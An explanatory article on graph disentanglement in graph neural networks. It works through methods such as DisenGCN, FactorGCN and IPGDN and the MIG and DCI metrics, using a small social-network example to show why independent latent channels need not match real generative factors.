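# Graph disentanglement: whether the latent factors learned by graph neural networks match real generative factors

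## What graph disentanglement claims and how a match is measured

A graph is a set of objects, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. Social networks, molecules and citation records all fit this form. Graph disentanglement is a family of machine-learning methods that divide what a neural network learns about a node, or about a whole graph, into separate parts, in the hope that each part represents one hidden reason why the graph looks as it does. Ma, Cui and colleagues (2019) brought the idea to graph neural networks in *Disentangled Graph Convolutional Networks*, and reported that hardly anyone had explored it there before. Many variants have followed. Papers on these variants often show parts that look separate, but it is harder to test whether the parts match the real reasons.

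### A network of plain edges

Anna works with Ben and Carla. She went to school with Dev and Elif, and Femi and Grace are her cousins. A website that stores this network gives Anna six identical edges, so you can see from them that she knows Ben, but not how. *Factorizable Graph Convolutional Networks* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) uses nearly the same example, in which friends and colleagues are connected by the same kind of "bare edge" that hides the relation. The network also has node features, a list of numbers for each person that might encode age, home town or the words in a profile.

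A graph neural network (GNN) computes a representation of each node, again a list of numbers, by combining the node's features with those of its neighbours. Ma and colleagues write one layer of such a network as

$$y_u = f\big(x_u, \{x_v : (u,v) \in G\}\big)$$

where $x_u$ holds the features of node $u$, the braces collect the features of all its neighbours in the graph $G$, and $y_u$ is the new representation. Message passing is the name for this step, in which a node receives and combines information from its neighbours along the edges. In a bare-bones version, $f$ averages seven feature lists (Anna's own and those of her six neighbours) and multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights. With a second layer on top, Anna's representation also picks up something of Ben's relatives and Grace's colleagues.

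Suppose the task is to predict Anna's profession. Ben and Carla are good evidence and the cousins are mostly noise, but a plain average gives everyone the same weight. Some GNNs learn attention weights, which can reduce the cousins' influence. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this but object that these GNNs still combine whatever remains into a single blend.

A generative factor is a real cause or variable in the process that produced the graph, such as a shared employer, a shared school, or kinship. A channel is one of the $K$ blocks into which a model divides a representation, so that $y_u = [c_1, \dots, c_K]$. In one of Ma and colleagues' experiments, the model divides 64 numbers per node into eight channels. A learned factor is whatever a channel encodes after training, whether or not it matches a generative factor. The researcher or an automatic search picks $K$, which may differ from the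 number of generative factors.

If the learned factors matched the real ones well, we could use the model to identify which hidden relation carried information along each edge, which the stored network doesn't record. DisenGCN, by Ma and colleagues, assigns $K$ weights to every neighbour through neighbourhood routing, which sorts neighbours into channels by similarity. Each neighbour's weights add up to one, and Ma and colleagues interpret the weight for factor $k$ as the probability that this factor is the reason for the edge. With three factors, Ben's weights might be 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. FactorGCN, by Yang and colleagues, instead produces factor graphs, which are copies of the input graph whose edge weights measure how strongly each edge belongs to one learned factor.

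From these weights, an analyst could report that the prediction of Anna's profession relied mainly on Ben and Carla, through channel 1, and that the cousins hardly mattered. But the model was trained without the labels "work" and "family". The analyst adds them afterwards, and they are correct only if channel 1 follows shared employers.

### Three claims under one word

In the wider literature, disentanglement usually means that a representation should "separate the distinct, independent and informative generative factors of variation" (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *Disentangled Representation Learning*). This definition combines several requirements, and graph papers tend to shift between them. *Learning Network Representations with Disentangled Graph Auto-Encoder* (2024) starts with a friendship network of colleagues, classmates and people with shared interests, then assumes that each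 node consists of $K$ independent components, one per latent factor. *GJDNet* (2026) describes the field as a search for subspaces that capture distinct factors and thereby improve interpretability. These descriptions contain at least three claims that need to be separated.

The weakest claim is that the channels carry different information, which is fairly easy to achieve. Ma and colleagues note that random starting weights are enough to make the channels differ at first, and that routing then keeps them different because each channel receives different neighbours and so a different training signal. Their evidence is a plot of the correlations between the 64 numbers in the representation, for an artificial graph they built from eight factors. The plot has eight dark blocks along the diagonal, which show that numbers correlate much more within a channel than across channels. Ma and colleagues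 conclude that the channels are "likely capturing mutually exclusive information".

Statistical independence is a stronger property than zero correlation, because it means that the value of one channel gives no information about the value of another. A correlation plot cannot establish this, since correlation measures only linear relations. For example, if $x$ is distributed symmetrically around zero, $x$ and $x^2$ have zero correlation even though $x$ determines $x^2$. *Link Prediction on Heterophilic Graphs via Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022) nonetheless takes five diagonal blocks in such a plot as a sign that its method can produce "independent factors". *Fair Graph Representation Learning via Sensitive Attribute Disentanglement* (2024) is more careful. It does not assume that splitting into channels makes them independent, and adds further training terms to encourage independence,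 including distance correlation, which is zero only when two variables are independent.

Neither property amounts to the claim that an explanation needs, which is that the channels correspond to generative factors. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, give this a precise form. Write $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for the generative factors and $\hat z_1, \dots, \hat z_K$ for the learned ones. The representation is disentangled if

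$$(\hat z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, \hat z_{\sigma(K)}) = (g_1(z_1), \dots, g_K(z_K))$$

for some reordering $\sigma$ and some invertible functions $g_k$ of a single variable. The model may list the factors in any order and measure each on any scale, but no learned factor may mix two generative ones.

Anna's network shows how the first two claims can hold while the third fails. Give every person two hidden numbers: $w$, which sets how many colleagues they link to, and $f$, which does the same for relatives. Let both follow the standard bell curve across the population, independently of each other. Now suppose a trained model has two channels with these contents:

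$$c_1 = \frac{w+f}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad c_2 = \frac{w-f}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The first channel, $c_1$, is something like general sociability, and the second, $c_2$, is something like a tilt towards work over family. They carry different information, and they are independent because the sum and difference of two independent bell-curve variables with equal spread are always independent. But neither channel matches the work factor or the family factor. Suppose Anna has $w = 1$ and $f = 1$, so that $c_1$ is about 1.41 and $c_2$ is 0. She then retires, and $w$ drops to −1 while $f$ stays the same. Now $c_1$ is 0 and $c_2$ is about −1.41. Both channels moved although only the work factor changed, so an analyst who had labelled either channel "family" would wrongly report a change in Anna's family life.

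The error does not show up in prediction accuracy either, which can be high even when the channels completely fail to match the factors. The two channels together contain exactly what $w$ and $f$ contain, and a final layer that reads all channels at once, as DisenGCN's does, can undo the mixing with a few weights. This is a small example of the identifiability problem. The factors are identifiable if the distribution of the data determines them, and Moran and Aragam stress that independence is not enough to guarantee this.

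Independence is not necessary for a match, either. If many people in Anna's town work in family firms, $w$ and $f$ are correlated, and channels that track them accurately must be correlated too. A training term that rewards independence would then push the model away from a match. *Context-Aware Interpretable Representations for Retrieval and Graph Convolutional Network Classification* (2026) raises this objection with the concepts "ocean" and "blue", which naturally occur together in images. Such a term assumes that the factors that produced the graph are independent. That assumption may be reasonable for some networks, but finding independent channels after training is not evidence that it was correct.

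### The mutual information gap

Testing correspondence directly requires knowing the generative factors and comparing them with what the model learned. Two scores for this comparison come from work on images and are also used in work on graphs.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, introduced the mutual information gap (MIG). Mutual information, $I(c_j; z_k)$, measures how much the uncertainty about a factor $z_k$ shrinks once one knows the latent variable $c_j$, a latent variable being one of the quantities that make up the learned representation. The total uncertainty about the factor is its entropy, $H(z_k)$. For each true factor, one finds the latent variable with the most information about it and the runner-up, takes the difference, and divides by the entropy. MIG is the average over the $M$ known factors:

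$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k=1}^{M} \frac{I(c_{\text{best}}; z_k) - I(c_{\text{second}}; z_k)}{H(z_k)}$$

Suppose half the people in the network work at a hospital and half at a mill, so workplace has an entropy of one bit. If the best latent variable supplies 0.8 bits of information about workplace and the second-best supplies 0.1, workplace contributes 0.7 to the average. If the second-best also supplies 0.8, workplace contributes 0.

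Chen and colleagues give two reasons for subtracting the second-highest mutual information. First, when one latent variable mixes factors, another usually does too, because the rest of the information about those factors has to be encoded somewhere. The subtraction lowers the score in that case. The sum-and-difference channels above are the extreme version. They are equally informative about $w$ and equally informative about $f$, so MIG is 0 even though the channels are independent. Second, the subtraction favors compactness, since a second variable doesn't need to encode a factor that one variable already captures.

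*Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) points out that MIG can be high even when one latent variable encodes several factors. Suppose one variable takes four values, one for each combination of two workplaces and two schools, and all the other variables are noise. That variable contains all the information about both workplace and school, so MIG is 1, the maximum, even though the model has not separated the two factors.

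MIG can also mislead when applied to channels, because each channel is a block of numbers. If eight numbers in one channel all encode the workplace, two of them may have the highest and second-highest mutual information with it, and MIG may be close to zero even though the channel matches perfectly. Chen and colleagues designed the measure to work for latent variables with several dimensions, so researchers can compute it on whole channels, though the information is harder to estimate there.

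### DCI

*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) introduces DCI, which scores disentanglement, completeness and informativeness separately. One trains a simple predictor for each known factor, with the learned representation as input, and records how much each latent variable contributes in a table of importances $R$, where $R_{ij}$ is the importance of latent variable $i$ for predicting factor $j$.

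Disentanglement looks along the rows and asks whether a latent variable serves one factor or several. Divide row $i$ by its total, so that its entries $P_{ij}$ add up to one. With $M$ factors,

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{M} P_{ij} \log_M P_{ij}$$

The negative of the sum is the entropy of the row, which is 0 when all the importance falls on one factor and 1 when the importance is spread evenly. The overall score $D$ is the average of the $D_i$, weighted by each variable's share of the total importance, so variables of no use for any listed factor get zero weight.

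Completeness does the same down the columns and asks whether a factor sits in one latent variable or in several. With $L$ latent variables and each column scaled to add up to one, in entries $\tilde P_{ij}$,

$$C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} \tilde P_{ij} \log_L \tilde P_{ij}$$

Informativeness is the accuracy of the predictors. It needs its own score because importances are shares, so a latent variable can have the largest share even when the prediction is very poor.

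Take two channels and two factors, work and family, and treat each channel as one variable. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each channel serves one factor and the score is 1. If they are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the entropy of each row is

$$-(0.9 \log_2 0.9 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1) \approx 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469$$

and the score is about 0.53. The columns hold the same numbers as the rows in this example, so completeness equals disentanglement throughout.

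| Importance rows | Entropy of each row | Disentanglement and completeness |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75) | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |

The scale is steep near the top. A score of 0.53 may sound like a half-failure, but it describes channels that are nine-tenths pure.

The sum-and-difference channels fall in the bottom row because linear predictors of $w$ and $f$ each give both channels equal weight. Informativeness is still perfect. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, use a linear mixture of this kind to show that a representation can reveal every factor exactly and still have $D = 0$. They also prove that a representation matches the factors up to order and scale, which is Moran and Aragam's definition, if it has as many latent variables as factors, all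 three scores equal 1, and an importance of zero means that the predictor ignores that variable. Real models score below 1, and their scores then depend partly on the predictor. In Eastwood and Williams's tests on computer-made images of a teapot, the same variational autoencoder (a network that compresses data and reconstructs it) had a disentanglement score of 0.67 with a linear predictor and 0.86 with a random forest, which averages many decision trees.

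MIG and DCI can give very different scores for the same model. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Steerable Factors When Graph Deep Generative Models Are Entangled*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied six scores to three pretrained generators, two for molecules and one for point clouds. For MoFlow, one of the molecule models, MIG was 0.031 and DCI was 0.953. Most of the other scores were also low, and Liu and colleagues judged the models entangled. Duplicated latent variables can produce this kind of disagreement. If two latent variables both copy the workplace and nothing else, each relates to a single factor, so DCI's disentanglement score is 1, but the gap that MIG measures between them is 0. DCI's completeness score would reveal the duplication, so there is good reason to distrust a DCI result reported as a single number.

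Even a high score shows only which learned features predict which factors in the data at hand. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested this on language models, using artificial sentences with four known properties (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area). The learned features had high disentanglement scores, though low completeness. But when the researchers altered the top feature for one property, other properties often shifted too. Their numbers should not be applied to GNNs, but the weakness is in the score, which involves no intervention (a deliberate change to one variable that leaves the other mechanisms as they were).

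### The list of true factors

MIG and DCI both require a list of the true factors and their values for every example. Stoehr, Yilmaz and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Interpretable Generative Parameters of Random and Real-World Graphs*, had this list because they generated their graphs themselves, from a number of nodes and a probability of linking any two of them. Their model reached a MIG of 0.62. An ordinary social network usually has no such list. *Exploring Edge Disentanglement for Node Classification* (2022) makes this point about Facebook, where edges form for various reasons but the data do not record the reason for any particular edge. Edge-based scores for factor graphs have the same problem, because they compare the model's edge weights with the true relations.

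When a dataset doesn't supply the true factors, researchers can build a substitute list. Dervishaj, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025), in *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?*, knew of no public recommendation dataset that supplies them. For three of their four datasets, they took the 100 most popular item tags, grouped them into 20 clusters, and assigned a user to a cluster if at least half of the items the user had interacted with belonged to it. Liu and colleagues used chemistry software to pick out 11 molecular fragments. These choices are sensible, but a tag cluster describes what people chose, not necessarily why, so a high score shows agreement with the researchers' categories without establishing what caused the choices.

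The list of factors can also omit a real one. Suppose some edges in Anna's network come from a choir that nobody listed, and one channel tracks choir membership perfectly. The model has found a real generative factor, but neither score reflects this. The channel doesn't help predict work, school or family, so its weight in the DCI average is close to zero, and MIG has no term for choir membership.

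## How the methods split a representation into factors

Graph disentanglement methods train without a list of the true factors. Where such a list exists, it is used only to evaluate the model, so something else has to determine what goes into each part of the representation. *Disentangling Hyperedges through the Lens of Category Theory* (2025) divides the usual design into three components: factor encoders (K small networks, each of which produces one part of the representation), a loss term that pushes the parts to differ, and a criterion that expresses a property the factors should have. The most common criterion on graphs is similarity. If two linked nodes have similar representations in part k, the model treats factor k as the likely reason for the link. DisenGCN is the standard example, and several later methods reuse its routing step.

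### One layer of DisenGCN

A DisenGCN layer takes a node $u$, its neighbours $v$ and all their feature lists. It first computes $K$ separate descriptions of each of these nodes $i$, one per channel:

$$z_{i,k} = \frac{\sigma(W_k^\top x_i + b_k)}{\lVert \sigma(W_k^\top x_i + b_k) \rVert_2}$$

$W_k$ and $b_k$ are the learned weights of channel $k$, and $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The division scales every description to length one. Ma and colleagues explain that without this scaling, a neighbour with very rich features, such as a long text, could distort the result. If a graph has no node features, the model uses each node's row in the adjacency matrix, which lists that node's links.

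Node features are rarely complete enough for $z_{u,k}$ to serve as channel $k$ on its own. Ma and colleagues give the example of a user who reads a site but never posts. The layer fills in the missing information from the neighbours, and for channel $k$ it should use only those whom $u$ knows because of factor $k$. The data don't show which neighbours these are, so the method relies on two hypotheses to identify them.

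- Hypothesis 1 concerns the neighbours as a group. Factor $k$ is likely to be the reason why $u$ connects with some of its neighbours if there are many of them and they resemble one another in aspect $k$. This doesn't involve the features of $u$ at all, so it still works for the user who never posts.
- Hypothesis 2 concerns a single edge. Factor $k$ is likely to be the reason for the edge between $u$ and $v$ if these two resemble each other in aspect $k$. This is quick to compute, but it can mislead when either node lacks information about the factor.

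Neighbourhood routing combines them. Each channel gets a centre $c_k$, which starts out as $z_{u,k}$ (Hypothesis 2). The layer then repeats two steps. It assigns every neighbour softly to the channels,

$$p_{v,k} = \frac{\exp(z_{v,k}^\top c_k / \tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_{v,j}^\top c_j / \tau)}$$

and moves each centre towards the neighbours it has just received (Hypothesis 1):

$$c_k \leftarrow \frac{z_{u,k} + \sum_v p_{v,k}\, z_{v,k}}{\big\lVert z_{u,k} + \sum_v p_{v,k}\, z_{v,k} \big\rVert_2}$$

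The product $z_{v,k}^\top c_k$ is large when the neighbour's vector and the centre point in the same direction. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights respond to differences in these products. Every round includes $z_{u,k}$ in the sum, which pulls the centre toward the node's own features. Ma and colleagues prove that the loop converges, and they ran seven rounds in their experiments. The layer concatenates the final centres to form its output.

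Both hypotheses assume that edges form between nodes because they are similar. This is plausible for colleagues and schoolmates. A relation between people in different roles, such as landlord and tenant, fits the criterion only if the learned projection happens to map both roles to similar values.

Routing adds no parameters. A final layer predicts the node's labels from all the channels together, and training adjusts every projection $W_k$ only to reduce the error in those predictions. So if mixing work and family in channel 1 lowers that error, training will mix them.

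Stacking layers makes the channels even harder to interpret. Each projection in the second layer can draw on every first-layer channel, so channel 1 in the second layer has no built-in connection to channel 1 in the first. The two layers can also have different numbers of channels. On three citation networks, the automatic search selected five layers, so an analyst tracing a prediction back to "the work channel" in the first layer would have to follow it through four rounds of mixing.

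### One round by hand

Take $K = 2$ and $\tau = 1$, and let node $u$ have the description (1, 0) in both channels. It has three neighbours:

| Neighbour | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | First weight for channel 1 | Second weight | After several rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.73 | 0.655 | 0.63 |
| $v_2$ | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| $v_3$ | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

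Both centres start at (1, 0). Neighbour $v_1$ has a dot product of 1 with the first centre and 0 with the second, so its weight for channel 1 is $e^1/(e^1 + e^0) \approx 0.73$. For $v_2$ the dot products are 0.8 and 0, which gives a weight of 0.69. For $v_3$ they are 0 and 1, which gives 0.27. Each neighbour's weight for channel 2 is 1 minus its weight for channel 1.

Now the centres move. For channel 1 the sum is

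$$(1,0) + 0.73\,(1,0) + 0.69\,(0.8,0.6) + 0.27\,(0,1) \approx (2.28,\ 0.68)$$

and scaling it to length one gives about (0.958, 0.287). The same calculation for channel 2 gives about (0.948, 0.317). With these new centres, the products for $v_1$ are 0.958 and 0.317, and its weight for channel 1 drops to 0.655.

In this example, repetition moves the weights towards one half instead of sharpening the assignment. Although $v_3$ belongs mostly to channel 2, it still contributes a quarter of its weight to the centre of channel 1, which pulls that centre away from $v_1$ and $v_2$. In the same way, $v_1$ and $v_2$ pull the centre of channel 2 away from $v_3$. The final weights still place $v_1$ and $v_2$ closer to channel 1 and $v_3$ closer to channel 2, but a reader who took them as probabilities would conclude that the assignment of all three edges is rather uncertain, even though the input separates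 them cleanly.

### A ceiling on the weights

The softness has a simple cause. ReLU produces no negative numbers, so every $z_{v,k}$ has only zeros and positive entries, and the centres, which are scaled sums of such vectors, do too. Two vectors of this kind with length one have a product between 0 and 1. The weight $p_{v,k}$ is therefore largest when the neighbour coincides with centre $k$, for a product of 1, and stands at right angles to every other centre, for products of 0. This gives

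$$p_{v,k} \le \frac{e^{1/\tau}}{e^{1/\tau} + K - 1}$$

Reversing the roles gives a minimum of $1/(1 + (K-1)e^{1/\tau})$. Training can't overcome either limit, because the projections can change only the vectors' directions, not their lengths.

| Channels | Even spread | Floor, $\tau = 1$ | Ceiling, $\tau = 1$ | Ceiling, $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.99995 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.9999 |
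| 8 | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.9997 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.999 |

Ma and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and searched over 4 to 32 channels for the first layer. Their correlation plot with eight diagonal blocks comes from a model with eight channels, in which no neighbour could have a weight above 0.28 for any channel. Even for a neighbour who is only a colleague, an analyst who read the weights as probabilities would see a 28% chance of "work" and about 10% for each of the seven alternatives. Ben's example weights from earlier (0.9, 0.05 and 0.05), which use three channels, would need a temperature of about 0.35 or lower.

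At temperature 1 with eight channels, a neighbour that holds no information about factor $k$ still keeps a weight of at least 0.05, which is 40% of an even share. Ma and colleagues expect the search for clusters to prune such neighbours, but routing at this setting can only reduce their weight in the average. The separate projections $W_k$ must then account for much of the difference between channels.

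This needn't hurt prediction, since a weight ratio of up to $e$ to 1 between channels can be quite useful to a classifier, but it does limit what an analyst can learn from the weights. Ma and colleagues seem aware of the issue, because they remark in their list of settings that a smaller temperature such as 0.1 should be more interpretable. At 0.1 the ceiling almost disappears, and the three neighbours in the worked example start with weights of 0.99995, 0.9997 and 0.00005 for channel 1.

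But sharper weights are not necessarily more accurate. The descriptions of $v_2$ are the same in both runs, and its weight rises from 0.69 to 0.9997 only because the temperature is lower. At temperature 0.1, a difference of 0.3 between two products produces odds of 20 to 1. Although the weights sum to one like probabilities, they are not calibrated against the real reasons for edges, so it seems safer to treat them as similarity scores.

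### Penalties for dependence

DisenGCN's loss has no independence term, although later papers sometimes describe the method as if it did. For example, *Context-Aware Interpretable Representations for Retrieval and Graph Convolutional Network Classification* lists it among methods that decompose a graph into "independent factor graphs". Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019) were the first to add an independence term, in *Independence Promoted Graph Disentangled Networks*. Their model, IPGDN, keeps the routing but drops the temperature. This is equivalent to setting the temperature to 1, so the ceiling also applies to IPGDN with ReLU. The model then adds a penalty based on the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC).

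HSIC compares two sets of paired measurements. For each set, one computes a table of similarities between all pairs of points, using a similarity function called a kernel. If points that are close together in one set also tend to be close in the other, the sets depend on each other and HSIC is large. For two channels $c_i$ and $c_j$ with $n$ numbers each, the formula is

$$\text{HSIC}(c_i, c_j) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\, \text{tr}(A R B R)$$

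where $A$ and $B$ are the two similarity tables, $R$ is a matrix that subtracts averages, and tr is the sum of the diagonal. IPGDN minimises the classification loss plus $\lambda$ times the sum of HSIC over all pairs of channels, with $\lambda$ setting the balance.

With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian one, HSIC is zero exactly when two variables are independent. Liu and colleagues chose the inner product, and they acknowledge that this kernel detects only second-order dependence. One can see how little remains by working the formula out. With $A = c_i c_i^\top$ and $B = c_j c_j^\top$, it collapses to

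$$\text{HSIC}(c_i, c_j) = \left( \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{p=1}^{n} (c_{i,p} - \bar c_i)(c_{j,p} - \bar c_j) \right)^2$$

where the bars denote averages. This is an ordinary covariance, squared.

The penalty has a more serious problem, which a better kernel would not solve. The formula pairs the $n$ coordinates of one node's two channels, so it compares the first number in channel 1 with the first number in channel 2, and so on, all for the same person. This covariance within one person's representation doesn't measure whether work and family are independent, because independence is a property of a population.

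The penalty can be zero even when each channel determines the other. Suppose a model with four numbers per channel gives everyone at the hospital $c_1 = (1,1,0,0)$ and $c_2 = (1,0,1,0)$, and everyone at the mill $c_1 = (0,0,1,1)$ and $c_2 = (0,1,0,1)$, all divided by $\sqrt{2}$ to have length one. For every person, the covariance between the entries of $c_1$ and $c_2$ is zero, so the penalty is zero. Yet either channel is enough to identify the person's workplace, and therefore the other channel. In Liu and colleagues' formulation, the penalty also covers only the labelled nodes, which are 140 of the 2,708 nodes in the citation network Cora.

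They motivate this with the example of "roommate" and "classmate", which are different reasons for a link but would have redundant representations because roommates are a subset of classmates. If both reasons operate in a student network, though, this is another case of correlated factors, like work and family in a town of family firms. *Adversarial Graph Disentanglement* (2021) has the same aim but uses an adversarial term to constrain the dependence between components.

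### Factor graphs and a discriminator

FactorGCN changes what the method splits. Instead of sorting each node's neighbours separately, it builds factor graphs that cover the whole network. For an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, the coefficient in factor graph $e$ is

$$E_{ije} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\Psi_e(h'_i, h'_j))}$$

where $h'_i$ and $h'_j$ are the transformed features of the two nodes and $\Psi_e$ is a one-layer network that outputs a score. Message passing then runs on each factor graph separately, and the model places the results end to end.

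In FactorGCN, the coefficients of an edge don't have to add up to one. Yang and colleagues wanted this because two people can be friends and also live in the same city. If Ben were Anna's cousin as well as her colleague, FactorGCN could give their edge a coefficient of 0.95 in both factor graphs, whereas DisenGCN would have to divide a total of one between them. FactorGCN could also give an edge coefficients near zero in every factor graph. Because its score has no upper bound, FactorGCN doesn't have a ceiling like the one on routing.

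Without a further constraint, several factor graphs might be nearly identical. Yang and colleagues therefore number them and train a discriminator, a second network that receives one factor graph and predicts its number. All factor graphs carry the same node features, so the discriminator can only distinguish them by their edge weights. The total loss is the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the discriminator's error. Both networks are trained to reduce that error, unlike in adversarial training, where one network is trained to increase it.

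This loss rewards factor graphs that the discriminator can tell apart. Suppose factor graph 1 contains the edges among Anna's older acquaintances, factor graph 2 contains those among the younger ones, and both mix colleagues with cousins. If the two graphs have reliably different shapes, the discriminator can identify each one every time. The numbering is arbitrary, so the loss does not favour a split into work and family over this one. Only the task loss could do that, and only if the task labels depended on the difference between work and family.

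### A fixed region for every channel

Routing uses one neighbourhood at a time. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *LGD-GCN* that a channel can therefore mean different things in different parts of the graph, and that nodes with two or three neighbours provide too little information for routing. Their model keeps the routing step, again with ReLU, and adds a global description of the channels.

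It assumes that the output of channel $k$, across all nodes, comes from a bell-shaped cloud with its own centre $\mu_k$ and spread $\Sigma_k$. A first loss term pulls each node's channel towards the centre of the matching cloud, measuring the distance relative to the spread:

$$(c_{i,k} - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} (c_{i,k} - \mu_k)$$

A second term keeps the clouds apart. For each channel of a node, the model computes the likelihood of its value under each of the $K$ clouds and scales this list to length one. The lists form the columns of a matrix $F$, and the model maximises the determinant of $F^\top F$, which is the squared volume that the lists span. With two channels and likelihoods in the proportions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the determinant is about 0.95. If both channels have proportions (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.

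The model then connects each node to its nearest neighbours within every channel, anywhere in the graph, and passes messages along these new edges. Two people who have never met can exchange information in channel 1 if their values there are similar. This is an advantage in a sparse graph, but the new edges depend on what the channel already encodes. If channel 1 mixes work with family, its new edges will connect people who are similar in that mixture.

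The two loss terms concern where the channels lie, not what varies inside them. If everyone in the network had exactly the value $\mu_1$ in channel 1 and $\mu_2$ in channel 2, with the two centres far apart, the first term would be at its minimum and the second close to its best value, but the channels would hold no information about anybody. The classification loss prevents this collapse in practice. Still, a channel that matches the work factor has to differ between the hospital and the mill, and the first term by itself makes people's values in a channel more alike. Guo and colleagues also found that too much weight on the diversity term lowers accuracy on Citeseer, another citation network.

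### Contrastive learning

All the methods described so far need task labels. *Disentangled Contrastive Learning on Graphs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced DGCL, a model that learns representations of whole graphs, such as molecules, without labels. It makes an altered copy of each graph $G_i$ by dropping nodes, changing edges, hiding features or cutting out a piece, and learns representations in which the graph is closer to its own copy than to copies of other graphs.

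The encoder starts with ordinary message-passing layers and then branches into $K$ channels, each with its own network. Every channel plays the matching game separately. With $y_i$ standing for the identity of graph $i$, the probability of a correct match is

$$p(y_i \mid G_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(k \mid G_i)\; p(y_i \mid G_i, k)$$

The first factor in the sum is the importance of channel $k$ for this graph, which the model gets by comparing the channel's output with a learned prototype vector. The second is the probability that channel $k$ finds the right copy. Training maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of this sum because the logarithm itself is hard to optimise directly.

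DGCL has no separate term to keep its channels different. Li and colleagues argue that it doesn't need one because dividing the matching task into $K$ subtasks enforces independence, and that the model's inductive biases encourage representations that "match the ground truth factors behind the graphs". The formula supports this less strongly than they suggest. Suppose all $K$ channels compute the same thing and each finds the right copy with probability $P$. The importance weights add up to one, so the weighted sum is also $P$ and the lower bound equals $\log P$. Duplicated channels therefore score as well as a single channel of the same size. Specialised channels score higher only if specialising makes matches easier. It may well do so, because each channel is small and different graphs have different distinguishing features.

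The training objective still favors features that survive the alterations to the graph. If random edge changes remove the evidence of a real factor, training does little to make the channels encode it, even if that factor was important in generating the graph. The researcher's choice of alterations is therefore itself an inductive bias.

### Variational models

A variational autoencoder also trains without labels, but it learns by reconstructing its input. Its encoder gives each latent variable a mean and a spread, and its decoder rebuilds the data from a random draw from the resulting distributions. *Interpretable Deep Graph Generation with Node-edge Co-disentanglement* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapts this method to graphs with features on both nodes and edges. In its example of a computer network, each machine's processor load concerns only nodes, the distance between machines concerns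 only edges, and download volume concerns both because it varies with traffic on the links.

Their model, NED-VAE, has a group of latent variables for each case: $z_f$ for the node features $F$, $z_e$ for the edge features $E$, and $z_g$ for joint patterns. The encoder for $z_f$ receives only node features, the encoder for $z_e$ only edge features, and the encoder for $z_g$ both. The node decoder uses $z_f$ and $z_g$, and the edge decoder uses $z_e$ and $z_g$. Training maximises

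$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(F \mid z_f, z_g) + \log p(E \mid z_e, z_g)\big] - \beta \sum_{s \in \{f,e,g\}} D_{KL}\big(q(z_s \mid \cdot)\,\Vert\,p(z_s)\big)$$

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction. In the second, $D_{KL}$ measures how far the encoder's distribution $q$ is from a fixed reference $p$, in which all variables are independent and standard normal. A larger $\beta$ pushes the variables closer to independence but also removes information about the graph, so reconstructions get worse. Some variants therefore put the extra weight only on the total correlation, which is zero only when the three groups are independent of one another.

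The encoder for $z_f$ never receives edge features, so $z_f$ can't encode a property of the edges that leaves no trace in the nodes. No other method described so far restricts the type of factor a part can hold in this way. But $z_g$ has no such restriction, because it receives everything and feeds both decoders. The model could store processor load in $z_g$ and leave $z_f$ empty, and the objective would have the same value. Nor does the objective make each variable within a group represent a single factor, since the penalty is the same for the sum-and-difference channels in Anna's network as for the unmixed factors.

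*Learning Network Representations with Disentangled Graph Auto-Encoder* again splits each node's representation into channels, and trains them to reconstruct the graph's links. The encoder uses a variant of routing without ReLU, so products between unit vectors can fall to −1. This raises the maximum weight to $e^2/(e^2 + K - 1)$ for $K$ channels, or 0.88 for two channels and 0.51 for eight. One set of weights divides each neighbour among channels, and a second set ranks the neighbours within each channel, so one neighbour can matter a lot in several channels. In the variational version, each channel also passes through its own normalising flow, a chain of invertible functions that lets its distribution take more complicated shapes than a bell curve.

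The decoder is based on the idea that any single factor is enough to create a link, so two nodes should be linked when they are similar in at least one channel. It computes the similarity in each channel and takes the maximum. Of all these objectives, this comes closest to the story about Anna, where one reason is enough for an edge. However, the decoder then adds the inner product of the full representations, which sums over all channels, so the model can also predict a link from many weak similarities even when no single channel explains it.

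To keep the channels distinct, a discriminator predicts which channel a projected vector came from. This constraint is weaker than statistical independence, though the paper presents it as a way to enforce independence. If channel 1 stores the workplace in its first two numbers and channel 2 stores the same workplace in its last two, with zeros elsewhere, the discriminator can identify the channel perfectly even though both channels contain the same information.

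### Designs from 2026

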